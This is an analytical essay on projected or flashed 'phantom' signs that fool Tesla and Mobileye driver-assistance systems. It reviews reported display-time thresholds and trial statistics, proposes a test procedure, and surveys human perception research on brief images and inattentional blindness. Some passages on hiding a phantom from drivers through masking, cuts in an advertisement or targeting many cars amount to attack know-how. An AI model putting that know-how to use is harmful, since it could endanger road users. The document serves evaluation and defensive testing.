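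For emergency braking, a false pedestrian matters more than a false stop sign. The team projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Model X with the older HW2.5 hardware towards it, with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car slowed to 14 mph, as the news site Security Affairs reported in January 2020. Wired reported, in an article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University, that the car stopped for a pedestrian that appeared "for a fraction of a second". The team itself reported that the car slowed, not that it stopped, and gave no duration for the image. Neither account gives the shortest time a projected pedestrian must be visible for the car to respond.

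### Which figure belongs to which system

Later accounts repeat these durations, sometimes for different systems. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, a security company's blog post about the researchers' 2021 talk, gives a figure for each product. Thubron's *Researchers show how hacked billboards could force Tesla's autopilot into a collision* and Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) repeat the durations from the Wired article.

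| Duration | System and response | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Mobileye recognises a projected speed sign | Nassi and colleagues, 2019 test |
| 125 ms | Mobileye is fooled | Ben-Gurion University, Schneier on Security, Thubron, Kaspersky |
| 125 ms | Tesla stops for an advertisement | Nassi and colleagues, project page |
| 125 ms | No system named | Security Affairs |
| 400 ms | Tesla is fooled | Kaspersky |
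| 416 ms or 0.42 s | Tesla detects the sign every time, or is tricked "reliably" | The team's account of the 24 videos, Ben-Gurion University, Schneier on Security |
| 0.42 s | Older version of Autopilot is tricked | Thubron |
| 500 ms | Tesla with HW3 stops for an advertisement | Nassi and colleagues, workshop paper |

The two Mobileye figures may be compatible. At 24 frames a second, a sign can last two frames (83 ms) or three (125 ms), but not any length in between. If the team retested the Mobileye with the projector they used for the Tesla, a device that needs 100 ms would have failed at two frames and succeeded at three. Kaspersky's 400 ms is probably 416 ms rounded down.

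The conflict between 125 ms and 500 ms in accounts of the Tesla's stop is harder to explain. The article in Security Affairs reproduces an early version of the project page, which gives 125 ms for both a phantom in an advertisement and one projected from a drone. It lists HW2.5 and the Mobileye as the systems tested, so the 125 ms advertisement apparently predates the demonstration with HW3. Whoever updated the project page may have attached the old duration to the new video, but this is a guess.

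It is also unclear which hardware needed 416 ms. Thubron attributes the figure to the second-most-recent version of Autopilot, which would be HW2.5, but the Wired article Thubron cites does not specify the version. If Thubron is right, the duration test and the billboard demonstration used different hardware, and the threshold from one may not apply to the other.

Kaspersky mistakenly treats the display times as reaction times. It calculates that the Tesla's 400 ms corresponds to almost 7 m of travel at 60 km/h, but this is how far the car moves while the sign is lit. The distance it covers before reacting also depends on how long the software takes to process the image, which none of these experiments measured.

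The number of outlets that give 125 ms for the Mobileye adds little confidence, since all of them report the work of one team.

### How much fifteen successes prove

Ten-frame signs appeared 15 times in the Tesla test. Suppose that the car detected all of them. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%, so

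lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 15, the limit is 0.82. A car that detected such signs 82% of the time would detect all 15 in one test out of 20.

The table gives the corresponding limits for other durations. If every trial fails, the last column gives the highest success rate compatible with that result.

| Duration of the sign | Showings | Lower limit if all succeed | Upper limit if all fail |
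|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (42 ms) | 24 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 frames (125 ms) | 22 | 87% | 13% |
| 10 frames (417 ms) | 15 | 82% | 18% |
| 12 frames (500 ms) | 13 | 79% | 21% |
| 18 frames (750 ms) | 7 | 65% | 35% |
| 24 frames (1 s) | 1 | 5% | 95% |

The signs displayed for the longest durations were shown the fewest times, although the team reports 100% detection for them. Pooling the 105 showings of eleven frames or more raises the lower limit on the detection rate to 97%, but this limit applies to the average over all those durations, so the rate at eleven frames alone could be lower.

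To demonstrate 99% reliability at one duration with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 independent successes without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The 300 showings in all 24 videos would barely have been enough. A manufacturer likewise needs 299 trials in which the car never responds to show that a flash of some duration works less than 1% of the time.

By this standard, the Mobileye's failures below 100 ms prove little. If "a few" meant five attempts at a given duration, five failures would still be consistent with a success rate of 45%. The billboard demonstration, if it was a single run, shows only that the success rate is probably above 5%.

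All these limits assume independent trials, but in the ten-frame video the screen was blank for only 625 ms between signs. A tracker that keeps an object for two seconds after its last detection would still have the first sign when the second appeared, and a car with sign memory would keep it for as long as the car stood there. In the worst case, the system detected one sign and that detection was counted as all fifteen successes.

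Weaker dependence also reduces the evidence. If the results of any two showings in a video have a correlation ρ, n showings provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With an illustrative ρ of 0.2, 15 showings are equivalent to about four independent ones, and the lower limit falls from 82% to 47%.

The perfect scores also help test whether the Tesla needed so long because it missed frames. If the camera ran at 36 frames a second, the software required seven detections in a row, and the detector missed one frame in ten at random, a 417 ms sign would succeed about 83% of the time, and longer signs would occasionally fail too. The chance of all 105 showings of eleven frames or more succeeding would be about one in a thousand. Either the software did not work like this, or detections carried over from one showing to the next.

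### What is known about newer systems

The figures of 100 and 416 ms are for hardware that was on the market by 2020. More recent phantom experiments do not necessarily measure the shortest effective duration. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used small research vehicles moving at 1 to 2 m/s. The projector came on five seconds into each 13-second run and stayed on for the remaining eight. The phantom changed the steering considerably, but the experiment does not show whether half a second would have been enough.

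For production cars of the 2023 and 2024 model years, the work described so far gives only an upper bound of one second, which was long enough for three cars to store a real sign.

The two older figures may not apply to a car sold in 2026. The threshold depends on the camera, the detector and the confirmation rule, and a manufacturer can change the last two with a software update. A test result should therefore give the software version as well as the car model.

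### A test procedure

Before the first trial, the tester has to decide which response counts and check that the car can give it. Nassi and colleagues explain, for example, that the Mobileye's pedestrian warning works only in daylight and, in its standard configuration, below 50 km/h. Projected images work best after dark, so a tester who projected a pedestrian at night would get no warning at any duration and might wrongly conclude that the device was immune. The tester can avoid this mistake by first showing the car a real object of the same kind under the same conditions.

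The tester and the manufacturer should also agree in advance on what counts as an error. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, a reprint of an Ars Technica report, recounts a call in which Mobileye executives insisted that the 2019 test had revealed no flaw, because the device had seen a picture of a street sign and accepted it. Whether they are right doesn't affect the measured threshold, but it may determine whether the device passes the test.

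A camera pointed at the dashboard can record symbols and warnings. Detecting braking requires a log of the car's speed and a fixed criterion, such as a deceleration of at least 2 m/s² within three seconds of the flash. A few seconds of ordinary driving before each flash provide a baseline. One run can yield results for several responses, but each response needs its own curve.

An image may stay on the screen for a different length of time than the video file specifies. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second can show one frame of a 24-frame-per-second video for two refreshes (33 ms) or three (50 ms), but not for 41.7 ms. A sign meant to last 125 ms would need seven and a half refreshes, so it lasts 117 or 133 ms. A photodiode, a sensor whose current varies with the light falling on it, can measure how long the sign was lit. The tester can define the duration as the time the brightness stays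 above half its peak, and should record it on every trial because video players sometimes drop frames.

Next, the flash has to fall at random points in the camera's cycle. A random delay before each flash works only if the display can start a flash at enough different times. With a 60 Hz screen and a camera running at 30 frames a second, every flash starts at one of two points in the cycle, whatever the delay. Setting the screen to 50 Hz raises the number of possible starting points to five.

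After every trial, the car should drive past the sign's position to clear the sign from its memory, then return for the next trial. Waiting is not enough, since the stationary cars with sign memory still responded after a minute. To check that the memory has cleared, the tester can follow some successful trials with a blank.

A substantial share of the trials should be blank and randomly mixed with the others, and the person who scores the dashboard video should not know which ones they are. Two kinds of blank trial are useful. The first shows only the ordinary background or the unaltered advertisement. The second shows a plain patch with the same size, brightness and duration as the sign, which shows whether the car is responding to the sign or just to a sudden change in the picture. If the car does not respond in any of 59 independent blank trials of one kind, the tester can be 95% confident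 that its false-alarm rate for that kind is below 5%.

The tester then repeats the measurement at several contrasts, distances and speeds. In a moving test, the car's position should trigger the flash, so that a failure caused by long range is not mistaken for one caused by short duration. The tester should report size and distance together. A 30 cm sign on a screen 2 m away takes up as much of the camera's image as a 75 cm sign at 5 m, so a test like the one on the Tesla represents a sign that the car has almost reached. A more distant sign covers fewer pixels and may need a longer display.

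A short pilot test shows roughly where responses begin and where they become nearly certain. The main test can then use about six durations across that range and one much longer display to estimate the lapse rate. Forty trials at one duration give only a rough estimate. If the car responds in 20 of them, the 95% interval for its true response rate runs from 34% to 66%. Fitting a psychometric function to all the durations together gives a more precise threshold. The response rate on blank trials sets the lower limit of the curve.

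Trials from the same session share the same light, position and software state, so the threshold's confidence interval should reflect differences between sessions. One method is to draw whole sessions at random with replacement, fit the curve to them, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the resulting thresholds is the interval. A test report should give the durations at which the car responds in 5%, 50% and 95% of trials. The 5% duration matters most for safety, because an attacker who can target many passing cars does not need a flash that works every time.

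If the curve is measured well, its steepness can often show whether the threshold comes from a strict confirmation rule or an unreliable detector. With a fixed confirmation rule and a perfect detector, the response rate rises from zero to 100% within one camera frame period, which is 28 ms at 36 frames a second. Missed frames make the rise more gradual. In the earlier example, where the car needs seven detections in a row and the detector misses one frame in ten, the car would respond to 48% of 204 ms flashes but would not reach 95% until flashes lasted about 620 ms.

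Most mistakes in such a test leave a recognisable pattern in the results:

| Fault | Pattern in the results |
|---|---|
| The screen shows the sign for longer or shorter than intended | The curve shifts along the duration axis, and the photodiode readings differ from the settings by whole refreshes |
| The flash always falls at the same point in the camera's cycle | Near the threshold, the car responds on every trial in one session and on none in the next |
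| The car remembers earlier signs | Once a trial succeeds, all later ones do too, and the car responds to blanks that follow a success |
| The feature is off or unsuitable | The car does not respond to the longest display or to a real object |
| The car responds to the screen itself | The response rate in blank trials is well above zero |
| Some flashes come too early in the approach | The curve levels off below 100%, and the failures cluster at long distances |
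| The light changes during the test | Success depends on the time of day, even at a constant duration |
| There are too few trials | The response rate rises and falls irregularly as duration increases, and the intervals are wide |

A driving system can produce an unbroken run of successes because it has stored the sign from an earlier trial, or because the image always appears at the same point in the camera's cycle. A blank trial immediately after a success distinguishes the two, because the car will respond to a blank only if it has stored the sign.

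## Measuring the shortest image a person can see and recognise

A tester can ask a person what they saw, but the answer depends on how bright the image was and what came after it. Display time alone is therefore a poor guide to whether someone could have seen the image.

### Brightness can make up for duration

In 1885, Adolphe-Moïse Bloch asked whether a light could appear so briefly that nobody would see it. Gorea (2015) translated his report into English in *A Refresher of the Original Bloch's Law Paper (Bloch, July 1885)*. Bloch looked at a candle through a narrow tube while a motor spun a slotted cardboard box in between, so light reached his eye only as the slots passed. He calculated that a sheet of white paper lit by a candle 3.47 m away becomes invisible if it appears for 1/1119 of a second (0.9 ms). For exposures between about 2 and 52 ms, when he doubled the light's intensity,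 he had to halve its duration to make it disappear again.

Researchers now call this relation Bloch's law. At the detection threshold,

L × t = C, for t < t_c

- L is the luminance of the flash, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²).
- t is its duration.
- C is a constant for a given viewer, image and background.
- t_c is the critical duration, beyond which the law no longer holds.

Suppose that a viewer can just detect a 10 ms flash at 40 cd/m², so that C, the product of luminance and duration, is 0.4 cd·s/m². A 1 ms flash then needs 400 cd/m² and a 0.1 ms flash needs 4,000. There is no shortest visible flash, because a brighter one can always be shorter. A 40 ms flash needs only 10 cd/m². If the critical duration is 40 ms, lengthening the flash further does not reduce the luminance needed, and a 400 ms flash still needs about 10 cd/m².

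A camera adds up light in a similar way during each exposure. An attacker who dims a flash to hide it from people therefore also weakens it in the camera's image.

*Landolt C acuity follows Bloch's Law for short-duration flashes* (Ketz, Bach and Heinrich, 2026) reports a critical duration of about 30 ms for the small lights used in standard eye tests. The critical duration gets shorter as the background gets brighter, so a driver sums light over a shorter time by day than at night. It is longer for fine detail. In *Spatio-temporal low-level neural networks account for visual masking* (Polat, Sterkin and Yehezkel, 2008), viewers needed a little less than half as much contrast when a small striped patch was shown for 120 ms instead of 30 ms. Full summation would have cut the contrast needed to a quarter. Showing the patch for longer than 120 ms brought no further gain.

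The displays that fooled the Mobileye and the Tesla lasted 100 ms or more. Shortening them slightly would do little to hide them from a viewer, because viewers get most of the benefit of a longer look within the first 100 ms.

### Whether the law holds for shapes

Detecting a light is easier than reading a sign, and researchers disagree about whether Bloch's law applies to both tasks. Ketz and colleagues tested the law with the Landolt C, a ring with a gap at one of eight positions. They measured the smallest ring whose gap each person could locate, testing 19 people at five luminances and durations from 0.125 to 512 ms. They then compared combinations of luminance and duration that delivered the same total light.

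At the four lower levels of total light, with durations from 0.125 to 128 ms, brightness and duration were interchangeable. Average acuity within each level varied by less than one line of an eye chart. At the highest level, a long, dim presentation gave acuity at least two lines better than a short, bright one. The extra time may have helped viewers focus and think, or the brightest rings may have been too bright, since some participants described them as "washed out".

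Greene and Ogden (2013) came to the opposite conclusion in *Shapes displayed with durations in the microsecond range do not obey Bloch's law*. They used a board of 64 × 64 red lights to flash dots along the outlines of 360 objects, such as a teapot, and asked viewers to name each one. Viewers named 82% of the shapes when a certain amount of light arrived within 3 microseconds (µs). They named 5% when the same amount arrived over 6 µs and none when it arrived over 7 µs, whereas Bloch's law predicts no change.

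Both results could be right. Greene and Ogden's longest flash lasted 100 µs and the shortest in the Landolt C experiment lasted 125 µs, so the durations tested did not overlap. Greene and Ogden also point out that their red light is at the edge of the range the eye responds to. An ordinary screen cannot show an image for only 100 µs, so the exception hardly matters for a hacked billboard, though it could for a strobe lamp or a pulsed laser.

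Lanfranco, Canales-Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal exposure durations reveal visual processing priorities for different stimulus attributes*, built a display that could show pictures for a fraction of a millisecond, with nothing after them to interfere. In experiments with 32 people each, viewers needed about 0.4 ms to tell which side of the screen a lone face had appeared on, about 1.7 ms to distinguish a face from a scrambled version of it, and around 5 ms to identify its expression.

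*The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration to understand visual perception* (Mamassian and Wexler, 2026) objects that shortening such a picture just makes it fainter. Three people compared a face shown at full contrast for 2.8 ms with a paler one shown for longer. A face shown for twice as long looked equally strong at 45% contrast, and one shown for three times as long did so at 32%. Bloch's law predicts 50% and 33%.

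Lanfranco, Amerio and colleagues (2026), in *REPLY TO "The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration to understand visual perception"*, accept that duration is a form of intensity but dispute that judging a picture's contrast is the same as making out what it shows. In a new test with 18 people, upright faces were easier to find than upside-down ones at 4.9 ms, although the two had the same physical contrast and viewers judged them equally strong. Total light therefore can't be the whole explanation, and two road signs of equal brightness may have different recognition thresholds.

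Neither side treats the millisecond figures as absolute limits. A viewer who needs 5 ms for a well-lit face on a laboratory screen might need ten times that for a pale sign on a distant billboard.

### Time on the screen and time in the visual system

Visual sensation outlasts the light that causes it, so a glowing coal swung in the dark appears to leave a continuous streak. Psychologists call this visual persistence. Mamassian and Wexler report that images shown for less than 30 or 40 ms all seem to last equally long. Viewers can also draw briefly on a stored trace of the picture, called iconic memory, which lasts longer when the picture is shown for less time. As a result, a picture shown for 5 ms remains available for roughly as long as one shown for 30 ms.

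Recognising an image takes much longer than the exposure it requires, because processing continues after the image has gone. *Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search* puts the average processing time at 290 to 380 ms per item for deliberately difficult items, while some estimates of the minimum exposure are as low as 13 ms.

Backward masking cuts short a brief image's trace in the visual system by showing a second pattern, the mask, right after the image. *Visual word recognition* describes an experiment in which people judged the meaning of words shown for 17 ms, with the mask following after one of two delays. They could not judge two words at once when the delay was just long enough to recognise one, but they classified two words almost 95% correctly when it was 400 ms.

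Results with pictures fit this explanation. Greene and Ogden cite two studies that used no masks. Thorpe and colleagues (1996) asked whether a scene contained an animal, and Thurgood and colleagues (2011) showed animal photographs with a flashing backlight. Pojoga, Kharas and Dragoi (2020), in *Perceptually unidentifiable stimuli influence cortical processing and behavioral performance*, hid pictures in a stream of striped patterns that changed 60 times a second, so each picture had a mask before and after it.

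| Task | Time on screen | Mask | Correct answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an animal in the scene? (Thorpe and colleagues) | 20 ms | No | 94% | 50% |
| Identify an animal shown alone (Thurgood and colleagues) | 1 ms | No | 96% | Not stated |
| Identify an animal against a background (Thurgood and colleagues) | 1 ms | No | 83% | Not stated |
| Mammal or bird? (Pojoga and colleagues) | 33 ms | Yes | 49% | 50% |
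| Which of five pictures? (Pojoga and colleagues) | 33 ms | Yes | 21% | 20% |

The masked pictures were on the screen longer than the others, yet people could only guess at them. The experiments used different pictures and tasks, so the mask may not explain the whole difference. The word experiment is stronger evidence of the mask's effect because it changed only the mask's timing.

### A phantom in the middle of an advertisement

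An advertisement that resumes after a phantom can mask it. *Visual word recognition* suggests that any high-contrast pattern will work as a mask if it comes soon enough, including visual noise and upside-down characters. The pictures before the phantom can interfere too. *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate* reports that the first and last words in a rapid stream are easier to read because they have a neighbour on only one side.

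How well an advertisement masks a briefly shown sign depends on the part of the picture that covers the sign. Polat and colleagues placed masks above and below a small striped patch, 60 ms before or after it. The patch became harder to see when the masks were two stripe cycles away, but not when they were three away. The stop sign that halted a Tesla appeared in the upper left corner of a McDonald's advertisement. If that corner then returned to a plain colour, it would have masked the sign poorly, whatever the rest of the picture showed.

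Timing also limits what a mask can do. If the advertisement resumes as soon as the sign disappears, it masks the sign only after the viewer has had the full display time to process it. This could keep the viewer from perceiving a 20 ms sign, but 500 ms is longer than the average processing time for the difficult items in the visual search experiments.

Reading speed gives a rough idea of the range in between. With masks, the median reading rate in studies of rapid word streams is about 470 words a minute, or 128 ms per word. A stop sign shown for 125 ms would be visible for about as long as these readers need for a word. They have an advantage over a driver because they know where the next word will appear and can use the sentence to guess it. Still, the 416 ms that reliably fooled the Tesla is more than three times the reading time for a word, so masking is unlikely to prevent someone who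 is looking at the right spot from recognising the sign. Masking could make a difference below 100 ms, but no one has shown that these cars respond to images that brief.

### Rapid picture sequences

Potter developed a test in which pictures follow one another without a gap, each masking the one before. In an early study, viewers heard what to look for and then watched a sequence at 113 ms per picture. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* reports that they found the target more often than chance. Hagmann and Potter later described the target only after a sequence of six pictures, and viewers still performed above chance at less than 80 ms per picture. Viewers did not perform above chance at 80 ms when the pictures contained only coarse detail. This may be relevant to signs that are distant or seen from the corner of the eye, which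 give the viewer little fine detail.

The most cited figure from this work is 13 ms per picture, from Potter and colleagues (2014). It is hard to reconcile with the results of Pojoga and colleagues, who showed pictures for 33 ms and found that people could not identify them at all. The quality of the masks may explain the difference. Dense stripes cover the whole preceding picture with sharp edges, but a photograph with a large area of sky leaves part of it without such cover, and that part may remain available to the viewer for much longer than 13 ms.

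The measured threshold also depends on the criterion for success. "Above chance" may mean that viewers picked the right answer 60% of the time when guessing would give 50%. If viewers guess whenever they don't recognise a picture, that score means they recognised one picture in five. A tester who wants to know when most people can read a sign needs a higher accuracy criterion.

### Traffic signs in the laboratory

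In the 1980s, Avant and colleagues briefly showed viewers road signs with one of four messages (stop, left, right or slow), each as a word or a symbol. At 24 ms, viewers were at chance overall in judging whether a sign had appeared, but their accuracy still varied with the sign's message and format. In another task, viewers judged how long a display had lasted, and message and format affected their judgments at only 8 ms.

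People can locate a face shown for 0.4 ms, so signs that were undetectable at 24 ms must have been very faint or followed by a mask. These durations therefore don't apply to a bright roadside screen.

An overall score at chance can also hide differences between signs. Suppose that viewers say yes to 50% of the blanks, 60% of the stop signs and 40% of the slow signs. The average for signs equals the rate for blanks, but viewers are responding to some difference between the two signs. That difference could be the message or just the amount of light each sign reflects.

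Avant and colleagues later found that luminance had been a factor in their earlier work. By Bloch's law, a small difference in luminance at very short exposures has the same effect as a difference in display time, so controlling for it was essential. They did so in a new experiment with exposures of 16, 8, 6, 4 and 2 ms, and also tested shape, colour and words separately. Message and format still affected responses at exposures down to 4 ms, apparently without viewers first processing the shape, colour or words separately.

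These experiments show that some information from a sign displayed for 4 ms can influence a response, but not that a person can name the sign, so 4 ms is not an established recognition threshold.

### A procedure for human thresholds

The tester first chooses the viewer's task. To measure detection, the viewer can watch two intervals and pick the one that contained a sign. To measure recognition, every trial contains a sign, and the viewer picks its name from a fixed list. The list determines how much the viewer has to make out. A glimpse of red is enough to tell a stop sign from a blue parking sign, but telling apart speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 requires making out the digits. The signs on the list should have the same average luminance, for the reason Avant and colleagues discovered.

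Yes-or-no reports are faster and closer to what a driver would do, but they require catch trials, which contain no sign, to separate sensitivity from readiness to say yes. Pojoga and colleagues left the picture out of half the trials in their tests on monkeys, then subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. Computing d′ is better because subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of an observer's caution or eagerness. If the test uses a mask, the catch trials should also contain it. As in the car test, a few very long presentations give the lapse rate.

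There are two common ways to choose the durations. With constant stimuli, the tester fixes a set of durations and presents them in random order. Lanfranco and colleagues used seven equally spaced durations. With an adaptive staircase, the difficulty of each trial depends on earlier answers. Polat and colleagues lowered the contrast of their patch after three correct answers in a row and raised it after every mistake. This kind of staircase settles where the chance of three correct answers in a row is 50%. If p is the probability of one correct answer, then p³ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.79. About 40 trials were enough to measure one threshold.

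A staircase is quicker than the method of constant stimuli, but it concentrates its trials around one point. A tester needs the whole curve to compare people with a car at the 5%, 50% and 95% points. A sensible compromise is to find the right region with a short staircase and then use constant stimuli across it.

Very short staircases are unreliable. Ketz and colleagues used only 14 trials per run to keep their sessions bearable, and measured each condition twice. The two results could differ by about 0.3 on the logarithmic scale used for acuity, so the smallest readable ring could be twice as large in one run as in the other. In an earlier study with 18 trials, the corresponding figure was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5.

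The screen's refresh rate matters more here than in the car test, because human thresholds can be much shorter. A 60 Hz screen can show an image for 16.7 ms or 33.3 ms but nothing in between, which is far too coarse to locate a threshold in that range. Mamassian and Wexler used a 360 Hz monitor, which allows steps of 2.8 ms.

Ketz and colleagues avoided the problem by making the image's duration independent of the screen's refresh. They used a transparent liquid-crystal screen with no backlight, drew the ring on it in darkness and waited 700 ms for the crystals to settle. Then they flashed a panel of LEDs behind it. The ring was visible only while the LEDs were on, so they could show it for as little as 0.125 ms.

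The tester should measure the light instead of relying on the settings. Mamassian and Wexler's light meter was too slow to follow individual frames, so they alternated face and grey frames singly, in pairs and in threes, and compared the averages. They got 203, 203 and 202 cd/m², which shows that a frame was equally bright however many were shown in a row. The photodiode from the car test can measure how sharply each flash begins and ends, which an average can't show. Using the same screen and sensor for both tests also makes the durations directly comparable.

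The lighting in the experiment also has to match the lighting on the road. Ketz and colleagues dimmed the room to 3 lux, and Greene and Ogden dimmed it to 10 lux. Both are far darker than a street in daylight, so thresholds measured in these rooms should not be applied to daytime attacks.

With four signs to choose from, viewers who guess are right 25% of the time, so the halfway point of the psychometric function is 62.5% correct. In the eight-choice ring test, guessing gives 12.5%, which is why Ketz and colleagues aimed for 56.25%. Each viewer should have a separate curve, because a single curve through everyone's answers is flatter than any individual's. The spread of thresholds between viewers also matters because some drivers will see an image that the average driver misses.

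### Reports, forced choices and the word "subliminal"

The same image can have two thresholds for the same viewer, depending on what the viewer is asked. Suppose a flash gives a cautious viewer a d′ of 1, and she says yes to only 2% of blanks. She will say yes to about 15% of flashes. If she has to choose which of two intervals contained the flash, she will be right 76% of the time. To say yes to half the flashes, she would need a d′ of about 2.05, but a d′ of 0.95 is enough for 75% correct in the forced choice. If d′ grows in proportion to duration, her threshold by report is more than twice as long as her threshold by forced choice.

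Lanfranco and colleagues had viewers rate their experience after each trial on a four-point scale that started at "no experience". When single faces were shown for up to 1.25 ms, viewers' accuracy in locating them ranged from chance to nearly perfect, but viewers gave too few high ratings for the team to analyse how well the ratings tracked accuracy. They could often say where a face had been without feeling that they had seen it clearly.

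Researchers use "subliminal" loosely. In *Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice*, Garofalo, Sagliano and colleagues (2020) define a subliminal stimulus as one too weak to recognise explicitly but strong enough to activate the visual pathways. They apply the word to masked patterns shown for 16 ms and for 33 ms, although they describe the 33 ms patterns as perceptible. In a third experiment, participants reported whether they had seen each 33 ms pattern, which let the researchers analyse "seen" and "unseen" patterns separately. This is better than classifying patterns by display time, which does not determine what a particular person saw on a particular trial.

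To show that an image is subliminal, a tester needs both the viewer's report and a forced choice. A cautious viewer may say "I saw nothing" after seeing a faint flicker, so the report is not enough by itself. The forced choice is also insufficient alone, because someone who chooses correctly could have seen the image clearly. Viewers who deny seeing an image but choose correctly more often than chance have processed it without reporting it. If they deny seeing it and choose at chance, this is evidence that they could not make out whatever the choice tested.

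Even then, the image may have some effect. Pojoga and colleagues showed monkeys a masked picture for 33 ms, 200 times. When the monkeys later judged whether two views of a picture had the same orientation, they were correct 75% of the time for pictures they had been exposed to and 70% for new ones. In separate tests, they could not identify the 33 ms pictures but sometimes detected that a picture was there.

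Lanfranco and colleagues compared viewers' accuracy with their ratings in displays that paired a face with a scrambled one, and found no subliminal perception. For upright faces, ratings began to track accuracy at about 1.7 ms, roughly when viewers began to locate the faces. The team used no masks and suggests that masking may separate processing from awareness in other experiments. If so, viewers might be able to respond without awareness to a phantom followed by a busy advertisement, but not to one followed by a blank screen.

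Showing that viewers are at chance takes more trials than showing that they can see. If a viewer gets 50 out of 100 two-way choices right, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 40% to 60%. At 60%, the viewer could be recognising one sign in five and guessing the rest. With 200 correct out of 400, the interval narrows to between 45% and 55%, and the viewer could still be recognising one sign in ten.

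## Measuring whether a driver notices

A person who can recognise a sign shown for 20 ms in the laboratory may not notice one shown for half a second while driving. The laboratory viewer looks at the right part of the screen, has no other task and knows that a sign is coming. A driver may be checking a mirror or working out which exit to take, and has no reason to expect a stop sign inside a hamburger advertisement. Laboratory thresholds therefore overstate what drivers notice. Wolfe, Sawyer and Rosenholtz (2020), in *Toward a Theory of Visual Information Acquisition in Driving*, point out that existing theories do not directly address how drivers take in visual information, so experiments are needed to measure the difference.

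### Looking elsewhere

Suppose a driver glances at a roadside screen for half a second once every ten seconds. A flash of duration d that starts at a random moment overlaps a glance of length g with probability (d + g)/T, where T is the time from the start of one glance to the start of the next. The same formula applies to a flash and a camera's exposures. For this driver, the probability is 6% for a 125 ms sign and 10% for a 500 ms sign, so even a driver who recognised every sign that overlapped a glance would miss at least nine out of ten.

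The glance times are invented, and the calculation leaves out peripheral vision. A sudden change at the edge of view can draw the driver's gaze, but an eye movement usually takes about 200 ms to begin, so the driver would look too late to see a 125 ms sign but in time to see a 500 ms one. The screen's position also matters. When a Tesla stopped for an advertisement, the television showing it stood in the middle of the road, where any driver would look often.

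### Inattentional blindness

People also fail to notice clearly visible but unexpected objects while attending to something else, which is called inattentional blindness. In an early demonstration, an experimenter in a sheet walked back and forth across a cinema stage for 50 seconds during a trailer, and 32% of the audience did not report seeing the "ghost". In later laboratory work, between 25% and 75% of people missed a small square that flashed for 200 ms on a still display.

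Wood and Simons (2019), in *Now or never*, cite both results and ask whether people are more likely to notice the object if it stays longer. Their online participants watched four black and four white shapes move around a window and counted how often the shapes of one colour bounced off the edges. During the third 15-second trial, and only then, a cross also drifted across the window. Participants then said whether they had noticed anything new.

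| Time the cross was visible | Experiment 1 (229 people) | Experiment 2 (756 people) | Experiment 3 (488 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Not tested | 41% noticed | 62% noticed |
| 2.67 s | 39% noticed | 43% noticed | Not tested |
| 5 s | 44% noticed | 49% noticed | 65% noticed |

In the first two experiments, participants counted as having noticed the cross only if they also correctly identified its shape or colour. In the third, they only had to say they had noticed it, which may partly explain the higher rates of noticing.

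More than tripling the cross's time on screen raised the share of people who noticed it by eight percentage points in one experiment and three in another. Most of those who noticed it placed it near where it had first appeared. Wood and Simons conclude that people who don't notice such an object within the first 1.5 seconds mostly never do. The true effect of duration could be larger than their estimates. In Experiment 1, the difference in noticing between 2.67 and 5 seconds was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 18.

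Kreitz (2015), in *Inattentional blindness is influenced by exposure time not motion speed*, found instead that people noticed a slow object considerably more often than a fast one, apparently because it was visible for longer. Wood and Simons suggest this happened because the object stayed close to the line participants were watching. They found a similar pattern when the cross entered at the edge of the window, where participants were watching for bounces. Noticing rose from 41% at 1.5 seconds to 54% at 5 seconds.

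The noticing rate of roughly one half depends on the colours of the cross. In a pilot for Experiment 3, more than 90% of people noticed a cross in stronger colours at both durations, so Wood and Simons muted the colours so that a difference between the durations could show. A red stop sign on a bright billboard may resemble the pilot's cross more than the muted one.

The shortest display Wood and Simons used was also longer than the sign in the Tesla demonstration, at 1.5 seconds rather than half a second. If noticing depends mainly on the moment an object appears, a half-second sign might be noticed almost as often, but they did not test this. Their cross slid gradually into view, whereas a phantom appears all at once. A sudden appearance attracts attention strongly when nothing else is happening and less strongly when other things change at the same moment, so placing the sign at a cut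 in an advertisement would help an attacker hide it.

Fewer than half of the participants in Experiments 1 and 2 noticed the cross even when it was visible for five seconds. If noticing levels off below 50%, no duration can serve as a 50% threshold. A study of drivers should therefore report the share who notice at each duration, and give a threshold only if that share reaches the chosen level.

### What "unnoticed" means

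Studies of inattentional blindness usually rely on a yes-or-no question. Nartker and colleagues, in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested how much people who answer no have seen. They gave more than 25,000 participants one surprise trial each.

In the first of five experiments, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. The cross appeared for 200 ms on each trial, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared with it, to one side. When participants were asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told everyone that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

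If each of these people had either known the side or guessed, 27% of them would have known. That would lower the share who saw nothing from 28.6% to about 21%. Nartker and colleagues reject dividing people into those who saw the line and those who did not, and argue that awareness comes in degrees. On either view, some of the people counted as blind under the usual question had taken in part of what they denied noticing. Even 204 people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

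To measure how cautious people were about reporting an object, the researchers also questioned people who had seen no extra object. In their largest experiment, an orange or green shape crossed a busy display for five seconds. Of the people shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something, compared with 7% of those shown no shape. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, 84% would have reported the shape, and false alarms would have risen to 16%.

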